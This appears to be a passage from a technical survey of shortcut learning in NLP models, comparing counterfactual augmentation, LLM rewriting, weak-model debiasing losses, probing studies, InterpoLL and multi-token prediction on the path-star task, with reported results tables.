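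They also analysed a linear model in which the cue is as strong as all the legitimate features together. They proved that augmentation makes this model worse if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the legitimate signal, measured by squared strength. Editors would therefore have to change most of the features that matter to the task, which is difficult when they are told to change as little as possible.

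Mixing more types of edit improved accuracy on MNLI even when the training set stayed at 1,400 examples. The edits helped only in training sets below about 2,000 examples, and they helped a weaker model more. With the same amount of training data, BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with the edits and 59.7% with only ordinary data, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with the edits and 73.8% with only ordinary data. This difference between models accounts for much of the apparent conflict between the sentiment and NLI results, because the gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp came from BERT and older models. A reviewer's opinion is also usually spread over many words, so reversing it probably requires an editor to change more of the features that matter.

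The edits can also strengthen an old shortcut. Workers who needed a contradiction often added a negation, just as SNLI's original writers had. Joshi and He found accuracy of 55.7% with the edits and 63.3% without them on MNLI pairs that have a negation in the hypothesis but are not contradictions. The pizza example shows how an edit can strengthen the word-overlap shortcut too. Seven of the nine words in the entailed hypothesis, "The two children near the lady are eating something", occur in the premise. Changing "eating" to "drinking" leaves six, so the pair supports the rule that more shared words mean entailment.

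### How often an edit should change the label

Gardner and colleagues used their model of biased sampling to work out when edits remove single-word artifacts. Suppose the bias has left 150 reviews containing "amazing", of which 100 are positive (*r* = 0.5). Editors revise all of them but keep the word. If no edit changes the label, 100 of the edited reviews are positive. If every edit changes it, 50 are positive, and "amazing" now predicts a negative review. If each edit has an even chance of changing the label, about 75 are positive, and the word no longer predicts the label.

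The general formula allows for edits that add the word. Let *s* be the probability that the label changed, given that the edited text contains the word, and let *e* be the probability that the editor added the word. Then

*p*(positive | word, after editing) = (1 − *r*(*s* − *es* + *e*/2)) / (2 − *r*)

This equals one half only if *r* = 0, *s* = 1/2 or *e* = 1. If *r* = 0, the data had no bias to begin with. If *e* = 1, the word occurs only where an editor inserted it, which is impractical for ordinary text. The remaining option is *s* = 1/2, which means changing the label half the time.

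The proof assumes that words occur independently of one another, and that whether an edit adds a word is independent of whether it changes the label. Real edits violate this, because an editor replaces "awful" with "amazing" in order to change the label. Gardner and colleagues say that no human editing process could meet these assumptions, and treat the result as a guideline.

They checked it on two sets of edits that researchers had written by hand. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that are each about a paragraph, the median value of *s* across words was 0.43, and almost no word in the edited questions predicted the answer strongly enough to fail their *z*-test. For IMDb reviews, where every edit reversed the sentiment, *s* was 1.0, and the edited reviews deviated from balance about as much as the originals.

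Both results fit the proposition, but they describe only the edited examples, and counterfactual augmentation also trains on the originals. If every edit changes the label, the edits add 50 positive and 100 negative reviews to the original 100 positive and 50 negative, so "amazing" is exactly balanced. If half the edits change the label, the combined set has 175 positive reviews and 125 negative ones. So for words that editors leave alone, always changing the label is the better policy when the model trains on both versions. This is consistent with what happened to "horror" in the experiment by Kaushik and colleagues. Words that editors insert remain a problem under either policy.

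### Rewriting by language models

Language models have made it practical to edit examples to target particular cues. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, searched SNLI for word pairs that predict a label, such as "is sleeping". GPT-5-mini then rewrote the premises of examples containing them so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. This avoids putting new cues in the hypothesis, because each hypothesis now appears with two labels. A small model fine-tuned on 14,631 such pairs, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary SNLI data, got both versions right in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%. Its SNLI accuracy fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. But the same procedure produced the test pairs, so the gain is open to the same doubt as the earlier gains on edited SNLI.

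Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CoBA* that minimal edits lack variety. Their method breaks a text into short statements, changes the ones that determine the label, and has a language model write a new text from the result. It treats a word as legitimate if most of a group of classifiers rely on it, and as a possible shortcut if only a few do. That rule would miss a cue such as "sleeping" in SNLI if most of the classifiers had learned it.

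*RAZOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2024) instead replaces the original text with a rewrite that keeps its label. It represents each text by the positions of its words, weighted by how distinctive each word is. A text gets a high shortcut score if this representation differs from those of texts with other labels. GPT-3.5 writes several new versions of each high-scoring text and checks that the label still holds. The version with the lowest score replaces the original, and the process repeats.

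They tested the method on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which negation tends to go with false claims. Rewriting reduced the number of negation words in the claims by 36%. On a version of the test designed to exclude shortcuts, BERT's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 66.7% and RoBERTa's from 67.0% to 69.2%. BERT trained on rewritten SNLI scored 74.1% on MNLI, up from 70.2%, although results varied by about three points between runs.

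It's less clear that the shortcut score is responsible. The score measures how distinctive the word at each position is, but not which word it is, so it can't identify "not" as a problem. Yang and colleagues got worse results when they replaced their representation with a model's own embeddings, which suggests that the choice of score matters. A comparison with texts that GPT-3.5 rewrote without any score would show how much the score contributes.

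### Changing the cue at prediction time

One can also change the cue and keep the label. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) change the cue at prediction time instead of in the training data. Someone first has to name the cue and list its possible values. An editor then produces a version of the input for each value, the model makes a prediction for each version, and the method averages the predictions. If the edits change only the cue, the simple average cannot depend on which value the input originally had.

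They fine-tuned six open models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, on two tasks. In one, the model judges whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and the cue is a sentence at the end giving the user's opinion. In the other, it decides whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, and the cue is gender. At a cue strength of 0.95, 95% of the attorneys in training were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. At 0.50, gender did not predict occupation. The test data reversed any link between the cue and the correct answer in the training data.

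The table gives the probability that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. These models were trained only to predict the answer.

| Task | Cue strength | Ordinary prediction | Average over edits | Training on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.50 | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.788 |
| Maths | 0.75 | 0.585 | 0.796 | 0.790 |
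| Maths | 0.95 | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Occupation | 0.50 | 0.950 | 0.951 | 0.950 |
| Occupation | 0.75 | 0.837 | 0.886 | 0.947 |
| Occupation | 0.95 | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

With the strongest cue, averaging matched balanced training on occupations but fell well short on maths. The models had probably learned less about judging solutions when the user's opinion nearly always revealed the answer, and averaging can't restore a skill they never learned. But when the models were also trained to predict the input text, a version of the method scored 0.725 on maths, above the 0.688 for balanced training. This version can give more weight to edits the model finds more probable. Matton and colleagues suggest that these weights carry extra information about the label.

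A method can rank solutions well and still label many of them wrongly. On maths with the strongest cue, the averaged predictions in the table were right only 52.1% of the time, compared with 71.5% for balanced training. The three possible opinions were "correct", "incorrect" and "unsure", and in training both "correct" and "unsure" went mostly with correct solutions. If the solution itself leaves the model undecided, then under the paper's assumptions the model would give the three versions probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.95 of being correct. The average is 0.65, so the method labels the solution correct. A different cut-off could fix this, but choosing one requires some knowledge of the bias.

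Averaging also discards the cue when it would have helped. On test data with the same link as the training data, the ranking score fell from 0.964 to 0.676 on maths and from 0.992 to 0.945 on occupations.

The method also helped models that had not been fine-tuned on these tasks. They scored 0.113 on the reversed maths test because they mostly agreed with the user's stated opinion, and averaging raised the score to 0.609. The edits in the maths task are exact because they only swap one sentence for another. For the biographies, Claude Opus had to change names, pronouns and every other sign of gender, and a second model checked the result. A cue such as word overlap would be harder to vary without also changing the correct answer.

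## Training on what a weak model gets wrong

Instead of filtering or rewriting the training data, one can keep every example and reduce the influence of the easy ones. The usual method first trains a weak model, which should learn little except the easy cues. The main model then trains on the same data with an altered loss, so that examples the weak model gets wrong have much more effect than those it gets right. After training, one discards the weak model.

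### Two ways to make a model weak

If the cue is known, one can build a weak model that uses only that cue. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, did this for word overlap in MNLI, using a linear classifier with five inputs, including whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, what share of them do, and how close in meaning the two sentences' words are. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, used similar inputs for overlap, and a second weak model whose only input is the hypothesis.

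A weak model of this kind helps only with the cue it relies on. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used the hypothesis-only model, BERT's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 79.2% on the hard MNLI pairs, which are those a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Its HANS accuracy was 60.4%, slightly below the 61.9% of ordinary training. With the overlap model, HANS accuracy rose to 66.3%, but accuracy on the hard MNLI pairs barely improved. Using both weak models together gave 68.0% on HANS and 78.6% on the hard pairs.

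If nobody knows the cues, the weak model has to learn them from the data. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, used a small model, TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters to BERT's 110 million and scores 67% on MNLI. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, used a full-sized BERT but trained it for three passes over only 2,000 MNLI examples. They wanted a model that was right on 60% to 70% of the other training examples and very confident in nearly all its predictions. Confidence matters because a weak model with low confidence hardly changes how the main model trains.

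Both kinds pick up familiar cues. Sanh and colleagues looked at 1,000 training examples on which TinyBERT was confident and wrong. In 43% of them, it had predicted contradiction for a hypothesis containing a negation. In another 43%, it had predicted entailment for two sentences with at least five words in common. For example, TinyBERT predicted contradiction for a premise that describes Jon standing "in silence" and the hypothesis "Jon didn't say anything".

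### How the weak model changes the loss

The simplest rule, down-weighting, multiplies the main model's loss on each example by 1 − *b*, where *b* is the probability the weak model gives the correct label. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use a stronger version, debiased focal loss, which multiplies the loss by (1 − *b*)^γ, normally with γ = 2. With γ = 2, an example with *b* = 0.8 keeps 4% of its loss, and one with *b* = 0.1 keeps 81%.

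Product of experts multiplies the two models' predictions together. Let *p*ₖ be the main model's probability for label *k* and *b*ₖ the weak model's. The combined probability is

*c*ₖ = *p*ₖ*b*ₖ / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*b*ⱼ

and the loss is −log *c*ᵧ, where *y* is the correct label. Only the main model learns from this loss. The gradient with respect to the main model's score for label *k* (its output before the softmax) is *c*ₖ − 1 for the correct label and *c*ₖ for every other label. Ordinary training has the same gradient with *p*ₖ in place of *c*ₖ.

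Suppose there are three labels, the first is correct, and the main model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Training raises a score when its gradient is negative.

| Weak model's probabilities | Combined probability of the correct label | Loss | Gradients for the three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.40 | 0.92 | −0.60, 0.30, 0.30 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.17 | −0.16, 0.08, 0.08 |
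| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.13 | 2.05 | −0.87, 0.77, 0.10 |

In the first row, the weak model gives every label the same probability, and the update is the same as in ordinary training. In the second, the weak model already gives the correct label most of the probability, so the main model has little to learn. In the third, the weak model favors a wrong label. The update to the correct label's score is more than five times as large as in the second row, and most of the downward push falls on the label the weak model favors. For the combination to give the correct label 50%, the main model has to give it about 82% (if it splits the rest evenly).

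Down-weighting uses only the weak model's probability for the correct label, and Clark and colleagues built a case where this isn't enough. They started each MNLI hypothesis with a number that stood for one of the three labels. The number matched the correct label only 3% of the time, so it almost always ruled out one label. The weak model then gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so down-weighting shrank all the losses about equally. On test data with random numbers, accuracy was 68.1% after ordinary training, 70.4% with down-weighting and 77.3% with product of experts. A model trained with random numbers from the start got 78.9%.

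Multiplying the predictions is justified only if, once the label is known, the cue carries no information about the rest of the input. Clark and colleagues broke this condition by adding a second marker that showed when the first cue was unreliable. When the marker was present, the main model assigned the label suggested by the cue an average probability of only 22.5%, although 33% would have been right. It had learned to offset the weak model's wrong predictions, and it kept doing so after the weak model was removed.

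Their solution was to let the main model learn, for each example, how much to rely on the weak one. This worked on the artificial data, but on some real datasets the main model learned to ignore the weak model and use the cue itself. A penalty prevents this, but they chose its strength using the test sets. For BERT on HANS, the simplest method, down-weighting, scored highest at 69.2%, compared with 67.9% for product of experts, 64.0% for learned reliance and 62.4% for ordinary training. Results varied widely between runs, so the order of the first two may not mean much.

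### What the method gains on HANS and loses on MNLI

Sanh and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with TinyBERT as the weak model. The table gives average accuracy over six runs, in per cent.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | MNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 66.9 | 99.8 | 0.4 | 46.7 |
| BERT, ordinary loss | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 77.0 |
| BERT, product of experts | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 | 76.5 |
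| BERT, mixed loss | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 77.6 |

TinyBERT labels practically every HANS pair "entailment", so it is a good detector of the overlap shortcut. Product of experts more than doubled BERT's accuracy on the pairs where that shortcut fails. But BERT also lost 17 points on the pairs where entailment is correct, so its accuracy over both halves rose only from 62.4% to 68.8%. Part of the gain on the non-entailed pairs came from BERT predicting "not entailment" more often. The model that Clark and colleagues trained with product of experts shifted further in that direction, to 64.7% on the entailed half and 71.2% on the other.

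This effect becomes extreme with a stronger weak model. When the weak model had 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on the non-entailed half of HANS, but only 3% on the entailed half and 28% on MNLI, which is worse than guessing. The 97% alone would wrongly suggest that the method had worked very well. A weak model this strong gets most training examples right, so the main model learns little from those and largely learns from the exceptions.

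To recover some of the lost MNLI accuracy, the mixed loss adds the ordinary loss, with a weight of 0.3, to the product-of-experts loss. In the worked example, the gradient for the correct label's score would go from −0.16 to −0.34 when the weak model is right and from −0.87 to −1.05 when it is wrong. The easy example still counts for less, but the main model has to learn something from it. This looks like a good tradeoff on these datasets, because BERT kept most of its overall HANS gain (67.9%) and lost 1.2 points on MNLI instead of about 3. BERT with the mixed loss was also the only version that improved on the hard MNLI pairs, though by less than a point.

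Utama and colleagues got similar results with their weak BERT. Product of experts raised HANS accuracy from 61.5% to 68.5% and lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 80.7%. Both the gain and the drop were larger on pairs of Quora questions, where the task is to spot duplicates. Down-weighting raised the F1 score from 17.6 to 69.9 on test pairs with many shared words but different meanings, and lowered it from 87.9 to 75.7 on ordinary duplicates.

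These losses probably occur mostly because the main model no longer needs to solve the examples that the weak model handles well, which in effect shrinks the training set. Clark and colleagues, who give this explanation, would prefer a method that forces the main model to solve those examples by other means.

One partial answer is to bring the easy examples back gradually. Utama and colleagues slightly flattened the weak model's probabilities during training, which recovered 1.2 points on MNLI but lowered the HANS score by 1.7. In a test on the Quora questions, they flattened the probabilities completely by the end of training, and the main model's performance on the difficult pairs fell back to that of an ordinarily trained model. So a model can still learn the shortcut late in training, even after training mostly on harder examples.

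An older method called confidence regularisation gave a better balance. An ordinary model acts as a teacher, and the main model learns to match its probabilities. Where the weak model is confident and right, the method first makes the teacher's probabilities less certain. The main model still trains on the easy examples but is not trained to be very confident about them. It scored 83.9% on MNLI and 67.7% on HANS.

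### Whether weak models learn only shortcuts

All of this assumes that the patterns a weak model learns are not worth learning. Utama and colleagues trained ten weak models and tested them on MNLI pairs that a simple cue-based classifier gets wrong. The weak models scored 48% to 50% where the classifier used only the hypothesis and 56% to 59% where it used word overlap. Random guessing would score 33%, and a model that relied on the same cue as the classifier would score lower. The weak models may have used some other cue on these pairs, but a pretrained BERT has surely also learned something about entailment from 2,000 examples.

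Sanh and colleagues also tested reading comprehension, using SQuAD passages with an added sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. BERT's F1 score was 54.0 after ordinary training, 54.9 with product of experts and 56.8 with the mixed loss. If TinyBERT had learned only shortcuts, adding back some of the ordinary loss should have made BERT easier to fool, but its score rose. They suggest that TinyBERT had also learned useful information, and that removing all of it was a mistake.

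The same thing seems to have happened when they trained on SNLI. Product of experts lowered accuracy on the hard SNLI pairs from 81.2% to 78.1%, and the mixed loss raised it to 82.0%. On a set of diagnostic NLI questions, accuracy fell 6 points with product of experts and 2 points with the mixed loss. But on SciTail, a set of entailment questions about science, product of experts raised accuracy by more than 4 points. How much of the weak model's knowledge is worth keeping therefore depends on the test, which is a drawback because the method is meant for cases where the test isn't known in advance.

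### Whether the main model takes the same shortcut

Even if the weak model solves an example with a shortcut, a stronger model may solve it properly. *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* (Amirkhani and Pilehvar, 2021) tested this on MNLI and on FEVER, the fact-checking dataset. The main model was a BERT with ordinary training. The two weak models were TinyBERT and a BERT given only the hypothesis (or, in FEVER, only the claim). The paper considered only examples that both the weak and the main model got right.

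For each example, they removed one word at a time and recorded how much each model's score for the correct label changed. These changes show which words each model depended on. They then measured how similar the changes were between the two models. They had two people judge 1,000 examples to set the similarity below which the models counted as using different evidence. Their judgements agreed closely with the similarity measure.

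On MNLI, the main model used different evidence from the weak model on 32% of the examples, whichever weak model was used. On FEVER, it did so on about a third of the examples with the claim-only model and close to half with TinyBERT. In one MNLI contradiction, the weak model relied mostly on the word "never" in the hypothesis. The main model relied on the whole phrase "never worked" and on "worked" in the premise, which is much closer to how a person would reason.

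Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that down-weighting all the examples a weak model can solve wastes training data. They also point out that a main model that uses different evidence may be relying on a different shortcut. Word overlap would be especially hard to detect by deleting one word at a time, because it depends on many words at once. On two thirds of the MNLI examples, the two models used similar evidence. The assumption behind the method therefore generally holds, but it fails often enough to waste useful data. The obvious next experiment would be to restore full weight to the third of examples on which the models used different evidence, and see whether MNLI accuracy recovers without a loss on HANS.

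The differences were uneven across labels. The main model was more likely to use different evidence from the weak model when the premise supported the hypothesis, and more likely to rely on the same cue when the label was contradiction. Amirkhani and Pilehvar therefore suggest down-weighting examples with some labels less than others.

### The cue remains inside the model

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that a model that has stopped relying on a cue still represents it. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the vector that BERT computes for a pair of sentences just before its output layer. The probe had to tell whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Half of its examples had this property, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

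They also measured compression, which is the number of bits needed to record the probe's answers without the vectors divided by the number needed with them. A value of 1 means the vectors don't help, and a higher value means the cue is easier to read. The table shows results for MNLI. The last column gives accuracy on the lexical-overlap pairs in HANS where the shortcut fails.

| BERT model | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS |
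|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Ordinary training on MNLI | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts with TinyBERT | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| Debiased focal loss with TinyBERT | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The cue was easiest to read in the models that resisted it best. When Mendelson and Belinkov increased γ in the debiased focal loss, the cue became even easier to read. Compression and out-of-distribution gains were positively correlated in six of the seven combinations of cue and dataset. The exception was negation in MNLI, where the correlation was −0.26. Each correlation is a rough estimate because it rests on only six to eight models. On SNLI, two of the methods improved HANS accuracy even though they made word overlap harder to read than ordinary training did, so a method can reduce reliance on a cue without making it more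 readable.

One natural explanation is that a model must notice overlap before it can give a different answer from the weak model when overlap is misleading. A careful reader does the same, noticing that two sentences have identical words and then paying extra attention to word order. Mendelson and Belinkov also say that a more readable cue is not necessarily bad. When they probed for nine kinds of grammatical and other linguistic information, the altered training had hardly changed any of them. But the result means that these methods mostly change how a model uses the cue. The cue remains available, so the model could use it again if someone later retrained the output layer on biased data.

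Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, repeated the probing experiment. Their probe detected overlap with 88.8% accuracy after ordinary training and 92.4% after product of experts. To try to remove the cue from the vectors, they used a method that pulls together the vectors of examples with the same label but different cues, and pushes apart those of examples with similar cues but different labels. This lowered the probe's accuracy to 85.4%, so most of the information remained.

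*DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists that method at 84.2% on MNLI and 68.3% on HANS, in a table compiled mostly from earlier papers. Product of experts with the 2,000-example weak model did equally well on HANS but scored 3.5 points lower on MNLI. Weakening the cue inside the model therefore brought no extra robustness here, but it sacrificed much less accuracy on MNLI.

### Keeping the easy examples at full weight

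*DBR* proposes hiding words instead of reducing the weight of examples. Its method finds the words that most affect a model's prediction, hides them in some examples, and trains the main model to give similar predictions with and without them. It hides the words more often when a weak model given only those words is more confident in its prediction. It may also hide words that matter, such as "excellent" in a film review. Li and colleagues report 68.6% on HANS, compared with 62.4% for ordinary training, and no loss on MNLI. On the difficult paraphrase pairs, however, the method reached only 41.8%, compared with 57.4% for down-weighting.

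InterpoLL, short for "interpolated learning", has better results. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, start by training TinyBERT. They call the examples it gets right the majority and those it gets wrong the minority. Training the main model then goes as follows:

1. Take a majority example, such as an entailed pair with many shared words.
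2. Pick a random minority example with the same label, such as an entailed pair with few shared words.
3. Run both through the main model's encoder to get two vectors, *z*₁ and *z*₂.
4. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 0.5, and replace *z*₁ with (1 − λ)*z*₁ + λ*z*₂.
5. Compute the ordinary loss on the mixed vector, with the label that both examples share.

The model trains on minority examples unmixed. On average, a quarter of each mixed vector comes from the minority example, which dilutes the overlap cue but leaves whatever the two entailed pairs have in common at full strength. The easy examples still contribute to training, but the model has to learn more from them than the cue, which is close to what Clark and colleagues had asked for.

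BERT scored 75.6% on HANS with InterpoLL, compared with 62.4% after ordinary training and 71.8% with the TinyBERT version of product of experts. Its MNLI accuracy was 84.6%, only 0.3 points below ordinary training. On toxic comments, accuracy on the worst-scoring group rose from 63.5% to 73.9%. Larger models of other types also improved; T5 with 3 billion parameters, for example, rose from 78.9% to 84.5% on HANS. When Korakakis and colleagues reversed the mixing, so that majority vectors diluted the minority ones, accuracy on HANS fell. This is good evidence that the gains depend on the direction of the mixing and don't come merely from adding variety.

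They also say that InterpoLL reduces the cue in the model's vectors. The probe's compression for overlap was 2.7, compared with 2.9 for ordinary training, but that difference is within the variation between runs. A safer claim is that InterpoLL doesn't make the cue easier to read from the vectors, whereas product of experts did in the same test, with a compression of 3.9.

Wrong labels are a worry for any method that concentrates on hard examples. A good weak model will disagree with a wrong label, so product of experts will give that example an especially large update. Korakakis and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by corrupting 5% of the MNLI training labels. InterpoLL scored 64.8% on MNLI, while ordinary training scored 41.8% and a method that puts extra weight on a first model's mistakes scored 36.9%. The ranking of the methods is plausible, but the drop in accuracy is strangely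 large. Ordinary training had scored 84.9% with clean labels, and corrupting 5% of them should not halve its accuracy. I would want to see this result repeated before relying on it.

### Deleting the shortcut examples first

The paper's appendix has the most useful experiment for comparing filtering with a change in training. Korakakis and colleagues deleted every MNLI training example that had high word overlap and was labeled entailment, or had a negation in the hypothesis and was labeled contradiction. They then trained BERT on the rest, with and without InterpoLL.

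| Training data | Method | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of MNLI | Ordinary training | 84.9 | 62.4 |
| All of MNLI | InterpoLL | 84.6 | 75.6 |
| Known shortcut examples deleted | Ordinary training | 58.9 | 54.3 |
| Known shortcut examples deleted | InterpoLL | 65.3 | 71.9 |

Deleting the shortcut examples made ordinary training worse on both tests. It also created new shortcuts, a side effect that Gururangan and colleagues had warned about. In the remaining data, which the paper describes as having no known easy shortcuts, high overlap always means "not entailment" and a negation in the hypothesis always means "not contradiction". A model that followed the new overlap cue would label every HANS pair "not entailment" and score 50%, not far from the observed 54.3%.

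This is therefore a test of a crude filter. A filter that stopped when overlap no longer predicted the label might have done better. AFLite did improve accuracy on the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails. The test also lacked a random subset of the same size for comparison, so some of the drop on MNLI may come from having less data.

Even so, the last two rows use the same remaining examples, and changing the training raised the HANS score by 17.6 points. The skill could be learned from that data, but ordinary training didn't teach it. Deleting the known shortcut examples was not enough, and InterpoLL scored 19 points higher on MNLI and almost 4 points higher on HANS when they were left in.

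## Hiding the answer from the model's own training input

The remedies so far treat some training examples as easier than others. But when a model learns to write an answer of several tokens, every example can contain a shortcut, because training shows the model part of the answer. Under teacher forcing, the standard method, the model predicts each token of the answer from an input that includes the correct tokens before it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces the path-star task, a small puzzle that models fail to learn this way.

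### The path-star task

A path-star graph has a start node and several arms of equal length. The model gets a shuffled list of the graph's edges, the start node, and a target node at the end of one arm. It has to write out the arm that leads to the target. In this graph, the start is 4 and the target is 9:

```
     7 → 2 → 9
   ↗
 4
   ↘
     1 → 8 → 5
```

The input is "2→9, 4→1, 8→5, 7→2, 4→7, 1→8; start 4, target 9", and the answer is "4 7 2 9". Each graph uses different random numbers, so the model has to learn a general method.

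An easy method is to work backwards. Only one edge ends at 9, and it comes from 2. Only one ends at 2, and it comes from 7, which is next to the start. The first step must therefore be to 7. But teacher forcing makes this unnecessary for most of the answer:

| Node to predict | Answer so far, as shown to the model | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | Choose between 7 and 1 by tracing back from 9 |
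| 2 | 4 7 | Find the edge that starts at 7 |
| 9 | 4 7 2 | Find the edge that starts at 2 |

Only the first choice needs planning. The model can find the other nodes with a lookup, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions.

A model can achieve 95% of the possible reduction in loss without planning. With 100 possible node numbers, a model that guesses uniformly at random has a loss of about 4.6 per node. Lookups reduce the loss on 2 and 9 to zero, and guessing between 7 and 1 reduces the loss on the first choice to 0.69, so the average over the three nodes falls to 0.23.

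When such a model has to write the answer by itself, it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end. With *d* arms, it is right about one time in *d*. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs each: a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. All three scored about 49% with two arms, 19% to 20% with five, and 8% to 10% with ten. When the researchers started the answer with a random neighbour of the start node, on graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed that arm to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the target.

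### Why deleting examples cannot help

Every training graph is correct and has a single hard node followed by easy ones, so filtering can't select better examples. More data of the same kind doesn't help either, because the lookup works on all of it. Unlike the shortcuts in NLI, this one makes the model fail even on in-distribution tests.

The lookup gives the right nodes once the model is on the right arm, but it uses up the training signal. If the model had to find 2 by stepping back from 9, it would practise part of what it needs to choose 7. Once the lookup predicts 2 correctly, the loss on that node is almost zero and the model learns nothing more from it, much as with the one-date passages in reading comprehension.

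That leaves the first node, which is hard to learn from alone. The model has to chain several backward steps to find it, and one wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, so a partly correct method improves accuracy by almost nothing. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 to predict only the first node, it still scored 50.2% on graphs with two arms and 18.9% on graphs with five.

Blocking the lookup is therefore not enough, because the model also has to learn the backward steps from the later nodes. Masking the easy nodes out of the loss would not help, because the model would again be learning from the first node alone.

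### Reversing or hiding the answer

One remedy is to train the model to write the answer backwards, as "9 2 7 4". Each node then has only one possible predecessor, so the model never has to choose between arms. It still sees the earlier part of the answer, but the lookup is now the right method.

The other approach is to hide the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced every answer token in the model's input with the same dummy token, while still training it to predict the correct nodes. The model had to work out the whole arm from the graph alone. At test time, its input also had dummy tokens in place of the answer, so it could not build on its own earlier output.

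The table shows the percentage of graphs each model solved. The node count for an arm includes the start.

| Graph | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, hidden | GPT-2, reversed | Small model, hidden | Small model, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 100 |
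| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Hiding the answer either works almost perfectly or fails completely. In most of the failures, the model could not fit its training data, probably because it had no easy pattern to start from. Mamba scored 0.0% on every graph when the answer was hidden. On long arms, hiding the answer is worse than ordinary training, which gets half the two-arm graphs right.

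Where hiding did work, GPT-2 learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, as expected if it was working backwards from the target. Hiding also helped a small model learn three-digit addition from fewer examples, though slightly less than reversing the digits of the sum did.

Reversal is more reliable, but someone has to know in advance that the task is easier backwards. Most text is not easier backwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite work showing that training on reversed natural language gives higher perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token.

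### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction keeps the answer in the input but adds extra output layers, called heads, that predict the tokens two, three or more places ahead of each position. Given only "4", the second head has to predict "2" without access to "7", so the simple lookup doesn't work. After training, developers can remove the extra heads and have the model generate one token at a time as usual.

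In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on graphs with two arms of five nodes. With 500,000 training graphs, models trained to predict just two tokens at a time reached 100% accuracy, while models trained the ordinary way stayed at 50%.

They also analysed mathematically how a simplified two-layer transformer learns a graph with two arms of three nodes. In this graph, the node two places ahead is the target, which already appears in the input. Training the second head can therefore lead the first layer to attend to the target, and the second layer can learn to find the node just before it. Ordinary training mixes the signals for the two layers, which makes both steps harder to learn.

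Multi-token prediction does more than block the lookup. Huang and colleagues built a second task from binary trees, in which every node on the route branches, so the previous node never determines the next one. Models learned this task with ordinary training as they and their training sets grew, but multi-token prediction did better in most settings. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% with predicting seven tokens at a time. On Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

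Larger path-star graphs are harder. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025) used 300,000 training graphs per setting. They also tested their own method, token order prediction, which trains a model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | 3 arms, length 3 | 3 arms, length 5 | 5 arms, length 3 | 5 arms, length 5 |
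|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 33.8 | 32.5 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| Two tokens | 100 | 59.0 | 19.6 | 0.1 |
| Four tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19.5 |
| Token order | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

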